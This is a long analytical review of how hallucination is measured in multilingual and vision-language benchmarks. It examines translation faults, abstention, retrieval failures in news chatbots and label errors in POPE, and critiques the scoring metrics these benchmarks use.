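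Developers rely heavily on translated tests. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) lists five tests that appear in reports on leading models. Four are translated from English: three sets of maths problems (MGSM, MT-AIME24 and PolyMath) and MMMLU, a version of the multiple-choice exam MMLU. The fifth, INCLUDE, uses exam questions from each region.

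*OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) says that developers of leading AI agents mostly limit multilingual testing, if they do any, to knowledge benchmarks such as Global-MMLU, another translation of MMLU. It notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the report released with the model, has no multilingual results.

None of these tests produces a hallucination rate. Multiple-choice and maths tests record only whether an answer is right, so a wrong guess and an abstention get the same score. The Jais 3 report is more informative because it gives separate abstention rates for Arabic and English.

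### Four kinds of faulty item

OmnilingualGAIA2, a translation of GAIA2, contains some well-documented examples. GAIA2 tests agents (models that carry out tasks by using software) on a simulated phone with apps such as email and a calendar. OmnilingualGAIA2 isn't a hallucination benchmark, but translation can damage any test in the same ways. The results below are for Claude Opus 4.7, which had three attempts at each task.

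A mistranslation can change the right answer. One task is to find events whose titles begin with "Research". In Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, "titles" became "job titles". Claude filtered by job title, found nothing and failed all three attempts in each language, though it succeeded every time in English. The Indonesian version had a similar mistake, but Claude inferred the intended meaning and solved the task every time.

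Variant spellings of a name can break answer matching. The SimpleQA question about the Dutch scorer against Argentina has one answer in English, "Wout Weghorst", but Japanese writers spell the surname both ベグホルスト and ヴェグホルスト. A program that looks for an exact match would reject one of them. Translation can also create variants. In the Chinese version of OmnilingualGAIA2, condominiums appear under two labels, so an agent that filters by one can't find all the right properties.

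Some items can be translated accurately but depend on ideas familiar mainly to English speakers. Suppose a test of common misconceptions asks what happens if you step on a crack in the pavement. Many English-speaking children learn a rhyme that says it will break their mother's back, so the question tests whether a model repeats a familiar falsehood. Thai has no such rhyme, so the translated question tests very little.

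Translated questions about American topics can also make a model look better than it is. In NaijaFacts, models asked in Hausa did far better on questions about the United States than on those about Nigeria. A Hausa test made up of translated American questions would therefore overstate how much these models know about Nigeria, where most Hausa speakers live.

Translation can also add an ambiguity that the English didn't have. In another task, the user asks Claude to delete "my contact from the US", but there are two American contacts. The English singular shows that the user means one person, and Claude asked which one. Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian don't have to mark the plural, so the request can refer to both people. In all three languages, Claude deleted both contacts and failed every attempt.

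### How large a gap can the test create?

Suppose a model would score 60% in both languages if the translation were perfect, but translation makes 8% of the items unanswerable. The model gets 60% of the other 92% right, so its score is 0.92 × 60% = 55.2%, which is 4.8 points lower because of the translation alone. If the model never abstains, its wrong answers rise from 40% to 44.8%, and it seems to hallucinate more in the second language.

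A model's score falls by the share of faulty items multiplied by its true score, so better models lose more. If 8% of items are faulty, a model that should score 90% loses 7.2 points and one that should score 20% loses 1.6.

Caciolai and colleagues tried to measure how much of the gap between models' English and non-English scores comes from the test. On average, the seven models they tested scored between 8.8 and 18.4 points lower in ten other languages than in English. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 82.7% to 73.6%. An AI system then compared Claude's failed attempts with successful English ones and assigned a cause to each failure. It attributed 55% of the gap to Claude's own errors, 35% to translation faults and 10% to the program that checks the answers.

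Those percentages come from single attempts, but the scores of 82.7% and 73.6% count a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. A translation fault tends to make all three attempts fail, while a random error by the model may affect only one. Of the tasks Claude solved in English but never in the other language, 59% failed because of translation. Translation faults therefore probably explain more than 35% of the nine-point drop.

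Caciolai and colleagues also estimate that these faults made "only 6.4%" of all task-language combinations unsolvable. That is large compared with a nine-point gap, even though Claude would have failed some of those tasks anyway. The estimate leaves out faults that make a task harder but not impossible. For example, it doesn't count the mistake in the Indonesian "titles" task, because Claude solved that task.

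People checked only part of the benchmark. Five annotators reviewed 140 failures in seven languages and agreed with the assigned cause 91% of the time, though they were shown that cause and asked to confirm or reject it. Three linguists studied 16 tasks in detail. Google's Gemma 4 translated the benchmark, and nobody corrected the full set of translations.

The answer checker needed adapting too. Part of it is a judge model whose original instructions contained only English examples, so it could reject a correct reply for being in another language. Caciolai and colleagues rewrote the instructions and tested the judge on translated records of agents' work that people had already marked in English. Its agreement with the human marks, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.89 for Turkish to 0.97 for Chinese, where 1 is perfect agreement. It still made odd mistakes, such as failing a Spanish email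 for misspelling "Dupont" when the agent had spelled the name correctly.

Caciolai and colleagues also conclude that the gap between English and the other languages widens as models grow, but this depends on how one measures the gap. Among four Qwen 3.5 models, it was 8.1 points for the lowest-scoring model and 12.7 for the highest-scoring one. English scores also rose, from about 18% to 32%, so the gap shrank slightly as a proportion of the English score, from 45% to 40%.

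### Questions written in each language

The alternative is a native benchmark. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents one in the style of SimpleQA, with 1,064 questions about local history, beliefs, customs, language and culture. The languages are English, Chinese, Portuguese, Thai, Russian, Korean, French, Japanese, Malay, Indonesian and Spanish.

Native speakers searched sources in their own language, including encyclopedias, government sites, dictionaries and folklore websites. They wrote questions that each had one short answer that doesn't change over time, and gave a source for each. Chen and colleagues then checked the answers against retrieved evidence and used a language model to look for ambiguous questions. Inspectors fluent in the language reviewed the wording and sources, and native speakers checked the questions again. Very few of these questions could have come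 from an English benchmark, since an audit found direct evidence in English for only 43 of the 913 non-English questions.

Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the answers of 21 models, including its own. Human annotators agreed with 98% of its decisions on 600 answers in nine languages, and its accuracy was no different on its own answers. The table gives overall results for five models, followed by their F-scores in five of the languages.

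| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | English | French | Chinese | Thai | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9% | 29.6% | 2.6% | 74.9 | 79.7 | 56.8 | 71.0 | 52.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1% | 43.2% | 1.7% | 58.8 | 66.5 | 44.5 | 58.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50.4% | 48.0% | 1.6% | 60.5 | 55.1 | 50.9 | 49.5 | 34.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1% | 34.1% | 17.8% | 62.1 | 67.8 | 43.9 | 51.0 | 35.5 |
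| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.5% | 21.7% | 38.8% | 58.4 | 68.9 | 11.3 | 16.9 | 42.0 |

Chen and colleagues treat Claude Opus 4.7's very low scores in Chinese and Thai as a sign of uneven cultural knowledge, but abstention is a more likely explanation. Claude gave wrong answers to only about 231 of the 1,064 questions. It also scored 30.8 in Russian, and if it had attempted every question in these three languages, its F-scores would imply about 276 wrong answers in them alone, so it must have declined many. Opus 4.7 gave the fewest wrong answers of all 21 models, although it ranked seventh by F-score.

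The scores also can't show which cultures models know best, because the questions aren't equally hard. Chen and colleagues say the Thai and Portuguese sets are easier, and the Japanese set has more questions about deep history and belief systems. They also used GPT-5, DeepSeek V3 and ByteDance's Doubao to gauge difficulty, and questions these models usually answered correctly could be revised or replaced. This may put models related to those three at a disadvantage.

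Comparisons with other benchmarks don't settle how much harm translation does either. A Qwen 3.5 model came second on both SimpleQA and Chinese SimpleQA but eighth on MSQA. The MSQA paper presents such changes as evidence that existing tests miss cultural knowledge. The changes show that rankings depend on which facts a test covers, but they don't show the effect of translation, because SimpleQA was originally written in English and Chinese SimpleQA in Chinese.

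In a separate experiment, translating MSQA's questions into English raised the score from 21.1% to 25.5%. Any translation errors would have lowered the English score, so they can't explain why it was higher. The small increase also suggests that most of the answers missing before translation were missing in English too.

### What do the common tests measure?

Even a perfectly translated benchmark may not measure what developers want to know. Skorobogat and colleagues argue that the usual multilingual benchmarks mostly measure reasoning and factual recall. They ranked six open models by their scores on MT-AIME24 and INCLUDE, then compared these rankings with those from English tests of the same skills and from LMArena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' answers.

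| Multilingual test | Correlation with a similar English test | Correlation with LMArena ratings |
|---|---|---|
| MT-AIME24 (maths) | 0.94 | −0.09 |
| INCLUDE (regional exams) | 0.83 | −0.26 |

These correlations should be read with caution because the six models are two versions each of three models, one that reasons at length and one that doesn't. Long reasoning helps a lot with maths and much less with ordinary conversation, so this choice of models would lower the correlation between maths scores and user ratings in any language.

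The errors are better evidence. Skorobogat and colleagues sorted by hand the mistakes that one Qwen3 model made in 11 languages. In French, Russian and Thai, all its mistakes on the maths problems came from faulty reasoning, not from misreading the question. On INCLUDE, over 96% of its mistakes in Bengali and Chinese were factual. The models they studied also did most of their reasoning in English, whatever the language of the question.

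A hallucination benchmark can reasonably test factual recall, but its score then doesn't measure how well a model handles a language. INCLUDE has this limitation even though its questions were originally written in the languages it tests, so avoiding translation doesn't remove it.

Skorobogat and colleagues propose round-trip translation instead. A model translates an English text through four other languages and back into English. A judge model then compares the result with the original, so the judge needs to read only English. It starts from 100 and subtracts 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, such as a hallucination. A text passes if it scores at least 80. The benchmark, Lost in Translation, translates 200 texts along each of eight language routes. The table shows the share that passed.

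| Model | Three high-resource routes | Three medium-resource routes | Swahili, Arabic, Hausa, Amharic | Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish, Guarani |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.0% | 94.7% | 78.5% | 40.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89.0% | 81.3% | 60.0% | 4.0% |
| GLM-5, with reasoning | 89.8% | 80.0% | 30.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 67.7% | 46.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

Scores drop sharply in low-resource languages, but each text goes through five translations, so the scores aren't success rates for a single translation. If each translation preserved the meaning 90% of the time, independently of the others, only 59% of texts would keep their meaning through all five. The scores also combine hallucinations with omissions and other errors, so they don't give a hallucination rate.

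Simpler round trips, through one language at a time, produced a ranking of the six models that had a correlation of 0.94 with LMArena's, which means that only two neighbouring models swapped places. All seven languages in that comparison are well resourced, so nobody knows whether the method also predicts what speakers of Hausa or Guarani would prefer.

These results also suggest a problem with using models to translate benchmarks. If models lose the meaning of ordinary text in Amharic or Quechua, faulty items will be most common in the languages where researchers most want to measure a gap.

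### When translation makes a test easier

Faulty translation doesn't always lower scores. *CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) is a health benchmark in 15 languages, built from patient information that had already been professionally translated. GPT-4o wrote each English question from the English text, then used that question and both texts to write the version in the other language. Native speakers each checked 50 of the roughly 1,900 samples per language.

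The benchmark tests hallucination with three kinds of multiple-choice question. The first includes a misleading suggestion, such as that many clinicians now prefer option A because patients take it only once a day. The second contains deliberate nonsense that the model should reject. In the third, the correct choice is "none of the above". The published score is accuracy, so a higher score means less hallucination.

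A clumsy translation could make a misleading suggestion less convincing or deliberate nonsense easier to spot. A model might then score lower in English than in Hausa only because the English version is better written. To rule this out, bilingual doctors would have to compare how convincing the two versions are.

Another test in CLINIC shows how a higher score can mislead. Ghosh and colleagues asked 13 models about drugs approved in 2025, after the models' training, and told them to decline if they didn't know the drug. Eleven declined more often in Russian, Vietnamese and Bengali than in the high-resource languages, which include English. They may have been better at recognising unfamiliar drugs in those three languages, but a model that reads Bengali poorly might also decline because it doesn't understand the question, and the test would still score that as correct.

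### Translate, write natively or do both?

The main advantage of translation is that it gives every language the same items. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to translate 12 English datasets into *MuBench*, a benchmark with 61 languages and 3.9 million samples. Writing that many questions from scratch would be impractical.

Translation quality can also be good. People rated 100 matching questions per language from MuBench, which GPT-4o translated, and MMMLU, which humans translated. On a five-point scale for preserving meaning, MuBench averaged 4.71 and MMMLU 4.74. MuBench was clearly worse only in Chinese, at 3.85 against 4.31. But all the languages compared are widely used. For low-resource languages, Han and colleagues relied more on GPT-4o's ratings of its own translations.

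Those ratings came from translating each item back into English and comparing it with the original. This would probably catch the problem with "job titles", but it could miss the one in the request to delete "my contact". The Chinese could mean one contact or several, yet it can translate back into exactly the same English phrase.

Keeping the items identical across languages also shrinks the datasets. If Han and colleagues removed an item in one language because it was culturally unsuitable or badly translated, they removed it in all 61. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, is the MuBench dataset closest to a hallucination test. It lost the largest share of its questions, 28%, falling from 817 to 588.

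Small gaps between English and translated scores are especially suspect, because translation errors alone could cause them. GPT-4o scored an average of 70.0% on MuBench's version of MMLU, 2.3 points below its English score. The questions have four options, so a random guess is right a quarter of the time. If translation errors had forced the model to guess on just 5% of the questions, that would explain the whole gap.

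Native questions are better for testing what a model knows about the places where people speak a language and for comparing models within that language, while translated questions are better for comparing languages, if people check them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored the same in English and Arabic on SimpleQA Verified, whose Arabic version people had checked. This is a good sign for the translation, because we would expect the model to get about 58 fewer questions right in Arabic if 8% of them had been unanswerable.

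Mixed designs, such as NaijaFacts and ECLeKTic, can offer some of both advantages. In ECLeKTic, each language is the original for some questions and a translation for others, so researchers can check whether a model does worse on the translated versions. If it does, the translation is probably the cause.

A safeguard that takes less work is to have bilingual speakers check a random sample of items, then publish the share that is faulty. If they find 16 unanswerable items in a sample of 200, the estimate is 8%, with a margin of error of about 4 points. For the model that should score 60%, translation would account for a drop of roughly 2.5 to 7 points. Faulty items could therefore explain all of a measured 5-point gap, but only part of a 15-point gap.

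## Do documents and web search keep answers accurate in other languages?

In ECLeKTic, Gemini 2.0 Flash could nearly always answer in another language when its prompt included the right article. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system looks up documents and the model answers from them. Commercial chatbots do this by searching the web, so they have to find the right article themselves.

The model turns the user's question into a search query, a search program returns some pages, and the model picks out the relevant passage and writes an answer. Suppose someone asks in Hindi what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. A BBC Hindi article gives 7%, while English-language pages give 10–12%. If the model confidently answers "10–12%", the user can't tell from the answer why it chose that figure. The search may have returned an English page instead of the Hindi one, or it may have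 returned nothing useful, so that the model answered from memory. The model may also have had the Hindi article and misread it.

Some of these errors are not hallucinations. An answer copied from the English page is grounded in that page, and it may be true if the two figures cover different years or count sailors differently.

### News questions in six languages

The sailors example comes from *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, in which Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots about the day's news for 14 days in February 2026, with web search switched on. Each day, Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 questions from the articles of each of six BBC services. Local journalists write for each service, so the articles aren't translations of an English feed. In total, there were 2,100 questions and 12,600 answers. Each question had five options and was about one detail,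 such as the time and place of a car crash in Kanpur.

The table shows the share of correct answers. The English questions come from the US and Canada service and the French ones from BBC Afrique.

| Model | English | French | Arabic | Russian | Turkish | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 95% | 98% | 98% | 96% | 90% |
| Grok 4 | 97% | 96% | 98% | 98% | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 94% | 91% | 97% | 96% | 88% |
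| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 96% | 91% | 91% | 91% | 93% | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 86% | 87% | 87% | 86% | 75% |
| GPT-4o mini | 74% | 72% | 71% | 68% | 74% | 55% |
| Average | 91% | 89% | 89% | 90% | 90% | 79% |

Every chatbot did worst in Hindi. On average, the chatbots got 21% of the Hindi questions wrong, about twice the share in any other language. Their developers have since released newer models, so the exact scores are out of date.

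### Where the errors came from

Three language models sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 39%, the search found nothing useful, and in another 33%, the chatbot used a page on the same topic with different details. Together, these retrieval problems account for 71.5% of the errors. Only 3% came from misreading the right source. The percentages are approximate, since all three models agreed on the cause of just 55% of the errors. A failed search can also be the chatbot's fault, because it writes the query.

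Some of the errors were due more to the test than to the chatbots. The BBC reported that the television series *Dawson's Creek* averaged about six million viewers, but Grok 4 calculated an average of 4.95 million from the figures for each season, chose "five million" and was marked wrong. About 9% of the errors were formatting problems. In one, GPT-5 correctly named India's Cabinet Secretariat in its explanation but gave the letter of a different option.

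Misreading may be rare here because each question needs only one detail. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is an English benchmark that requires long answers with citations. On its research questions, web search cut GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate of invented or incorrect citations from 28% to 6% of claims, but the share of claims that the cited source didn't support fell only from 74% to 52%. It is unclear whether a multilingual counterpart exists.

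### What explains the Hindi result?

Suzgun and colleagues argue that the chatbots understand Hindi well enough but search badly in it. Another of their experiments supports this, because the gap between GPT-5's English and Hindi accuracy appeared only when it could search. With web search switched off, its accuracy fell by about 31 points on the English questions, to roughly 58%, and by about 15 points on the Hindi ones, to roughly 60%.

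Grok 4 cited BBC News only twice a day in Hindi, compared with about eight or nine times a day in each of the other five languages. If its search program rarely finds BBC Hindi pages, Grok will often miss the article that contains the answer.

The researchers also suggest that the chatbots rely too much on English sources. For Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. I find this less convincing, because English Wikipedia made up only 3.1% of the citations, and the Hindi outlets together may have accounted for far more. English Wikipedia was also among the three most-cited sites for Arabic, Russian and Turkish questions, where accuracy was about 90%.

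The study can't show how much of the gap comes from the language itself, because region and language change together. All the Hindi questions come from BBC Hindi, which publishes more local, transport and education stories than the other services, and the chatbots do worse on these topics in every language. When the researchers compared questions on the same topic, the gap shrank but didn't disappear. They sent every query from US servers, which may have made English pages more likely to appear in the results.

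Models might fail on an English question about a village in Uttar Pradesh just as often as on a Hindi one. Researchers could test this by asking the Hindi service's questions in English and the American service's questions in Hindi, as NaijaFacts did with its questions about three countries. The similar scores in the other five languages have the same limitation. If the Turkish questions were easier than the English ones, they could hide a disadvantage in Turkish.

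### Removing the answer options

People who ask a chatbot about the news don't usually give it five answers to choose from. On one day in April 2026, Suzgun and colleagues asked the same questions with and without answer options. Accuracy fell from 87% with the options to 70–71% without them, depending on which of three judge models marked the answers.

Lucky guesses explain only part of this drop of 16 to 17 points. If the chatbots knew 71% of the answers and picked at random for the rest, they would score about 77% when given answer options. The other 10 points probably arise because the chatbots could rule out some options or use them to guide a search.

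The drop in accuracy does not show that hallucination rose, because the judges marked replies such as "I could not find" as wrong. The results for individual languages also rest on too few questions to use. For example, GPT-5's 32-point drop in Arabic amounts to eight questions out of 25.

### Questions with a false premise

Users also misremember the news. To test how chatbots handle this, Suzgun and colleagues changed one fact in each of 100 questions. One question asked who was in the group of six survivors of an avalanche near Lake Tahoe, but the news article described the nine people who died. One answer option matched the nine victims exactly. A sixth option was "Insufficient information to answer".

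The table shows how often each chatbot chose the correct option and how often, in its explanation, it pointed out or corrected the false premise.

| Model | Chose the correct option | Noticed the false premise |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | about 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 36% |

On ordinary questions, these four chatbots scored between 88% and 96%. GPT-5's 19% is close to the 17% that random guessing would get.

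The first column overstates how misleading Claude was. On at least 32 of the 100 questions, Claude chose a wrong option but pointed out the false premise, so someone reading the whole reply would have seen a warning. GPT-5 gave no warning on 64 of the 100.

All of these questions were in English. Chatbots often need a good source to discover that a premise is false, so the Hindi results give us reason to suspect that they would do worse in Hindi, but this experiment doesn't test that.

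### When the passages hold no answer

A system that answers from documents should abstain when they don't contain the answer. A test of this must also include questions whose documents do contain the answer, because otherwise a model that always abstained would get a perfect score.

*Knowing When You Don't Know* (Thakur, Bonifacio and colleagues, 2023) introduced the NoMIRACL benchmark, which covers 18 languages. Native speakers wrote questions, a search program found up to ten Wikipedia passages for each, and the annotators marked which passages helped answer it. For a question about what the "AC" button on a calculator stands for, the search found the article on calculators, which didn't explain the button. Models had to reply either "Yes, answer is present" or "I don't know".

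The benchmark has two scores:

hallucination rate = wrong "yes" replies / all questions whose passages lack the answer

error rate = wrong "I don't know" replies / all questions whose passages contain the answer

The models only had to say whether an answer was present, not write one, so "hallucination" here means saying an answer was present when it was not. GPT-4's hallucination rate averaged 35.5%, Llama 2's was over 80%, and Mixtral's was the lowest, at 17.4%. But Mixtral also said there was no answer for more than 40% of the questions that had one.

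Hallucination rates were lowest in Swahili and Yorùbá. Thakur and colleagues suggest this is because these languages have small Wikipedias, so the search returned obviously irrelevant passages. The full results for one small model, Mistral 7B, suggest another explanation.

| Language | Hallucination rate | Error rate | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 43% | 8% | 25% |
| Swahili | 15% | 58% | 36% |
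| Yorùbá | 24% | 50% | 37% |
| Telugu | 74% | 18% | 46% |

As in BenHalluEval, a model that always gave the same reply would average 50%. Mistral has a much lower hallucination rate in Swahili than in English, but it also says "I don't know" to more than half of the Swahili questions that its passages answer. Overall, it is worse in Swahili at telling whether the passages answer a question. Some of the errors may come from the test itself. The researchers cut each passage to 375 tokens to fit ten into a prompt, which leaves less text in languages whose words break into more tokens and may have removed some answers.

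Changing the prompt had a similar effect. When the researchers asked Mistral to explain its reasoning first, its average hallucination rate fell from 40% to 30%, but its error rate rose from 26% to 34%. Repeating the instructions at the end of the prompt raised the hallucination rate to 56% and lowered the error rate to 10%. The average of the two rates stayed between 32% and 33%, so these prompts changed how readily Mistral abstained but not how well it judged the passages.

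More recent tests cover only parts of this topic. *RefusalBench* (2025) evaluated more than 30 models and found that, when given several documents, even leading models were right less than half the time about whether to refuse. It has no versions in other languages. *MTRACE* (2025) describes a bilingual system for texts from different periods. In a small test, the system refused all 10 unanswerable questions, but also 18 of the 40 answerable ones.

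An irrelevant passage can stop a model from answering a question it might have answered from memory. In *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination* (2026), three small models abstained on 81% to nearly 100% of questions when given an English paragraph that didn't contain the answer. Abstaining is correct if the model is supposed to use only the text it is given, but may be a mistake otherwise. A literature search found no multilingual successor to NoMIRACL that tests current models.

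### Questions in one language, documents in another

A company in Germany may have only English manuals for its chatbot to search. *XRAG* (Liu, Trenous and colleagues, 2025) tested this situation with questions about news from the second half of 2024. GPT-4o wrote 1,000 questions that each require facts from two English articles, such as how much Walmart and Aldi together gave to hurricane victims. People checked the questions and translated them into German, Spanish, Chinese and Arabic. The models received the two articles and six related ones that didn't contain the answer.

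The table shows the share of correct answers. All the articles are in English, and a reply in the wrong language counts as incorrect.

| Model | English question | German | Spanish | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62% | 56% | 57% | 55% | 55% |
| Nova Pro | 54% | 45% | 49% | 37% | 34% |
| Command R+ | 46% | 40% | 41% | 34% | 34% |
| Mistral Large | 43% | 37% | 40% | 31% | 19% |
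| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43% | 37% | 40% | 38% | 39% |

All five models did worse when the question wasn't in English. Some of the drop comes from models replying in English, which Mistral Large did most often, so the table doesn't show how much worse the models were at finding the facts. GPT-4o's lead may be inflated because it wrote the questions and was one of the three judges.

Irrelevant articles lowered GPT-4o's accuracy more than changing the language did. It answered 75% of the English questions correctly with only the two useful articles, and 62% when the six irrelevant ones were added. Switching to another language lowered accuracy by about 7 more points. GPT-4o scored 6% without any articles, so even a mix of useful and irrelevant articles in a foreign language helped a great deal.

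A second part of XRAG has 300 questions per language, with half of the articles in English and half in the language of the question. GPT-4o's accuracy averaged 57.6%. Asking the questions in English raised this to 58.3%, and translating the two useful articles into English as well raised it to 61.2%. Liu, Trenous and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is combining facts across languages rather than writing in a language other than English. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because asking the questions in English lowered accuracy by more than 3 points in the Spanish set, so a difference of 3 points could be chance.

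XRAG reports only accuracy, so it can't show whether the models invented answers or abstained when they failed to combine the articles. The models it tested date from 2024, and a search for a newer test of the same kind found none.

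## How is hallucination about images measured?

When a model describes an image, the image is the reference source. Checking the description is harder than checking a summary against a document, because a program can't search an image for a matching sentence. Someone first has to list what the image shows. For the two best-known tests, CHAIR and POPE, people listed only objects. Both therefore measure object hallucination, which is a claim that an object is in an image when it is not.

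### Counting the objects in captions

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced CHAIR for the captioning programs of the time. It finds the objects named in each caption, compares them with a list of what is in the image, and gives two rates:

CHAIR per object = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIR per caption = captions with at least one hallucinated object / all captions

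In one example, a caption describes a woman on a mobile phone sitting on a bench, but the image has no bench. One of the three objects is false, so the hallucination rate is 33% by object and 100% by caption.

The photographs come from COCO, a large collection in which people outlined 80 kinds of object. CHAIR uses a list of synonyms, so that "player" counts as a person, and a rule that stops "hot dog" from counting as a dog. It also accepts objects that people mentioned in their captions. For example, COCO labels dining tables but not coffee tables, so without the human captions a model that correctly mentioned a coffee table could be marked wrong.

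CHAIR checks for only 80 kinds of object. In the description of the blossom photograph that Bai and colleagues discussed, it could catch the invented benches but not the invented fence, the wrong colour or the false claim about onlookers.

The captioning models of 2018 mentioned an object that was not in the image in 7% to 18% of their captions. Training them to score well on CIDEr, a measure of similarity to human captions, often raised this rate. One model's CIDEr score rose from 108 to 117 after such training, while the share of its captions with a hallucinated object rose from 8% to 14%.

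CHAIR became harder to interpret once models could write at length. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked the multimodal model LLaVA for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description" of the same kind of photograph. The second request produced text about 40% longer, and the hallucination rate rose from 11% to 19% per object and from 33% to 63% per caption.

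Longer captions raise the rate per caption because they mention more objects. If each object a model mentions has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others, 14% of captions with three objects will contain an error, compared with 64% of captions with 20 objects. InstructBLIP had by far the lowest rates in Li and colleagues' test, but its captions were about a tenth as long as LLaVA's.

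Researchers still use CHAIR. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) applies it to detailed descriptions of up to 512 tokens, so its rates can't be compared with those for one-sentence captions.

### Yes-or-no questions

Li and colleagues designed POPE to avoid the problem of length. Models answer questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" about 500 COCO photographs. For each photograph, three questions are about objects in the image and three are about absent objects.

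The test has three versions, which differ only in how the absent objects are chosen. Suppose a photograph shows a bowl and a cup on a dining table. A question in the random version might be about a zebra. The popular version uses objects that are common across the whole collection, such as a car. The adversarial version uses objects that often appear beside the ones in the picture, such as a fork.

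The last two versions target a weakness that Li and colleagues found in captions, where roughly half of the objects that models hallucinated were among the ten most common in COCO. InstructBLIP's accuracy on POPE fell from 89% in the random version to 81% in the popular one and 74% in the adversarial one. In all three versions, it recognised about 94% of the objects that were present, so almost the whole drop came from answering yes to questions about absent objects.

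Some early models answered "yes" to nearly every POPE question. One of them, MultiModal-GPT, scored 50% on accuracy but 67% on F1, POPE's main score, which treats "yes" as the positive class.

For example, suppose a model answers 100 questions, half of which have the answer yes. It answers yes to 70 of them, and 48 of those answers are correct. Its accuracy is 76%, its precision 69% and its recall 96%. Of its 24 errors, 22 are wrong "yes" answers, so most of them come from a tendency to answer yes. The table compares this model, A, with two others that have the same accuracy.

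| Model | Says yes | Wrong "yes" | Wrong "no" | Accuracy | F1 | Absent objects accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 22 | 2 | 76% | 80% | 44% |
| B | 50 | 12 | 12 | 76% | 76% | 24% |
| C | 30 | 2 | 22 | 76% | 70% | 4% |

Only a wrong "yes" is an object hallucination, so the last column gives the hallucination rate on questions about absent objects. Ranking the three models by F1 gives the wrong order, with the one that hallucinates most at the top.

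The tendency to answer yes also weakens Li and colleagues' evidence that POPE is more stable than CHAIR. When they reworded the question in four ways, LLaVA's F1 stayed between 66.7% and 68.7%, while its CHAIR rate per object ranged from 11% to 19% across four wordings of the caption request. But LLaVA answered yes to at least 95% of the questions in the standard wording, and a model that always answers yes scores 66.7%, so its F1 had little room to change.

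### Wrong labels in POPE

POPE takes its answers from COCO's labels, which contain mistakes. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people recheck all 500 photographs. Of the "yes" answers, 9.3% were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous. For instance, COCO had labelled parsley as broccoli and a scooter as a motorcycle. Of the "no" answers, only 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous. Those errors were mostly objects that the original annotators had overlooked, such as people behind glass.

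Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous questions and rescored 17 open models. The table shows results for six of them, averaged over the three versions of POPE. The last two columns are calculated from the published counts.

| Model | F1 on POPE (rank) | F1 on RePOPE (rank) | Absent objects accepted, POPE | Absent objects accepted, RePOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 90.1% (1) | 91.3% (10) | 14.4% | 13.9% |
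| Ovis2-8B | 90.0% (2) | 94.1% (3) | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| Ovis2-4B | 89.9% (3) | 94.2% (1) | 5.7% | 5.4% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 89.7% (4) | 91.1% (12) | 13.6% | 13.1% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 88.7% (12) | 94.1% (2) | 4.3% | 3.9% |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 87.4% (14) | 92.9% (4) | 2.7% | 2.9% |

The F1 ranking changed a lot, partly because the original scores were so close together. The wrong labels had also penalised cautious models. For example, when parsley was labelled as broccoli, a model lost a point for correctly answering that there was no broccoli, while a model that said yes to anything green gained one.

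The correction hardly changed the hallucination rates in the last two columns. PaliGemma2-3B accepted the fewest absent objects of all 17 models both before and after it, although it ranked 14th on the original test. InternVL2.5-26B ranked first but accepted more than five times as many. Using F1 as the main score therefore hid the differences in hallucination at least as much as the faulty labels did.

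The averages don't show that the correction roughly doubled most models' wrong "yes" answers in the random version. This happened because the correct answer to questions like the one about broccoli changed to no. Ovis2-8B's count rose from 22 to 45, still under 3% of the questions about absent objects. The random version is now so easy that it can't separate good models, and Neuhaus and Hein recommend using harder tests alongside POPE.

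Training on similar questions can also raise the score. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained a model on about 160,000 yes-or-no questions about COCO's 80 kinds of object before testing it on POPE. Some of the gain may come from practice with the format and might not carry over to the descriptions that users ask for.

### Colours, numbers and contact

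Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) extended both designs in *AMBER*. They chose 1,004 images that they believed models had not trained on, and annotators listed every visible object, including backgrounds such as the floor. The annotators also recorded the objects' colours, shapes, numbers and actions, which objects were touching, and which absent objects a model might mention.

AMBER first has models describe each image freely. It calculates CHAIR for each description, along with coverage, the share of the listed objects that the model mentioned. A model that avoids errors by saying very little will have low coverage.

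| Model | Hallucinated objects, as a share of objects mentioned | Descriptions with a hallucinated object | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 4.6% | 30.7% | 67.1% |
| Qwen-VL | 5.5% | 23.6% | 49.4% |
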